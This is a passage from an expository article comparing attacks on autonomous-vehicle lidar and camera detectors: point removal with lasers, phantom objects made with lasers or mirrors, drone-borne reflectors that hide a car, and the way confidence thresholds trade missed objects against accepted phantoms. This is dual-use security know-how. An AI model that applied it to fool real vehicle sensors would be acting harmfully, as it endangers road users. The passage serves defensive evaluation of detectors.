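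In physical tests, the network restored 92% of the hidden vehicles in static scenes and 73% in the more realistic driving tests. That is a substantial improvement, but the network needs the complete signal, which most lidars discard. The same cue might help identify a phantom made with a laser, but Yoshida and colleagues tested only jamming.

On newer lidars, removal attacks therefore have an advantage over only some methods of creating false objects. Timing randomisation does not stop phantom objects made with mirrors, and it may not stop a rough wall of false points.

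### Access to the target and better detectors

Wang and colleagues argue that phantom attacks deserve more attention because hiding attacks typically require physical access to the object being hidden. This is true of a patch on a car or an object on its roof, which the attacker must place with the owner's cooperation or without the owner noticing. A phantom attack can instead use a poster on an empty road.

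The argument is much weaker for lidar. Of the 15 hiding attacks in the two tables by Guesmi and Shafique, only four depend solely on placing something on the target. Two use positions both on and near the target, and the other nine require only being near it. Some of these nine use a specially made object that hides itself, but others leave the target untouched. In one experiment, two drones carrying reflective surfaces made a detector miss a car. Removing lidar points with a laser also requires no contact with the target.

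A better argument for phantom attacks is that they don't require a real victim in the right place. To cause a collision by hiding something, an attacker needs a car or pedestrian in the vehicle's path while the attack is working. A phantom attacker only needs the vehicle to approach, although a collision may still depend on traffic behind it. OBJVanish is an extreme case of hiding, because the pedestrian carrying the objects is also the person the car might hit. The experiment is more useful as a test of how well detectors protect people than as a model of a likely crime.

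Phantoms may also matter more as detectors improve. In ATLAS, the more accurate detectors generally resisted removal attacks better but reported more injected objects, although their use of several scans may explain much of this.

Lowering the confidence threshold can create a similar trade-off. Suppose an attack lowers a real car's score from 0.8 to 0.35. A system with a threshold of 0.5 misses the car, but one with a threshold of 0.3 still detects it, so the lower threshold looks like a successful defence in a study of hiding attacks. However, it also accepts a phantom that scores 0.4, which the 0.5 threshold would reject, and a test that measures only missed objects wouldn't reveal this error.
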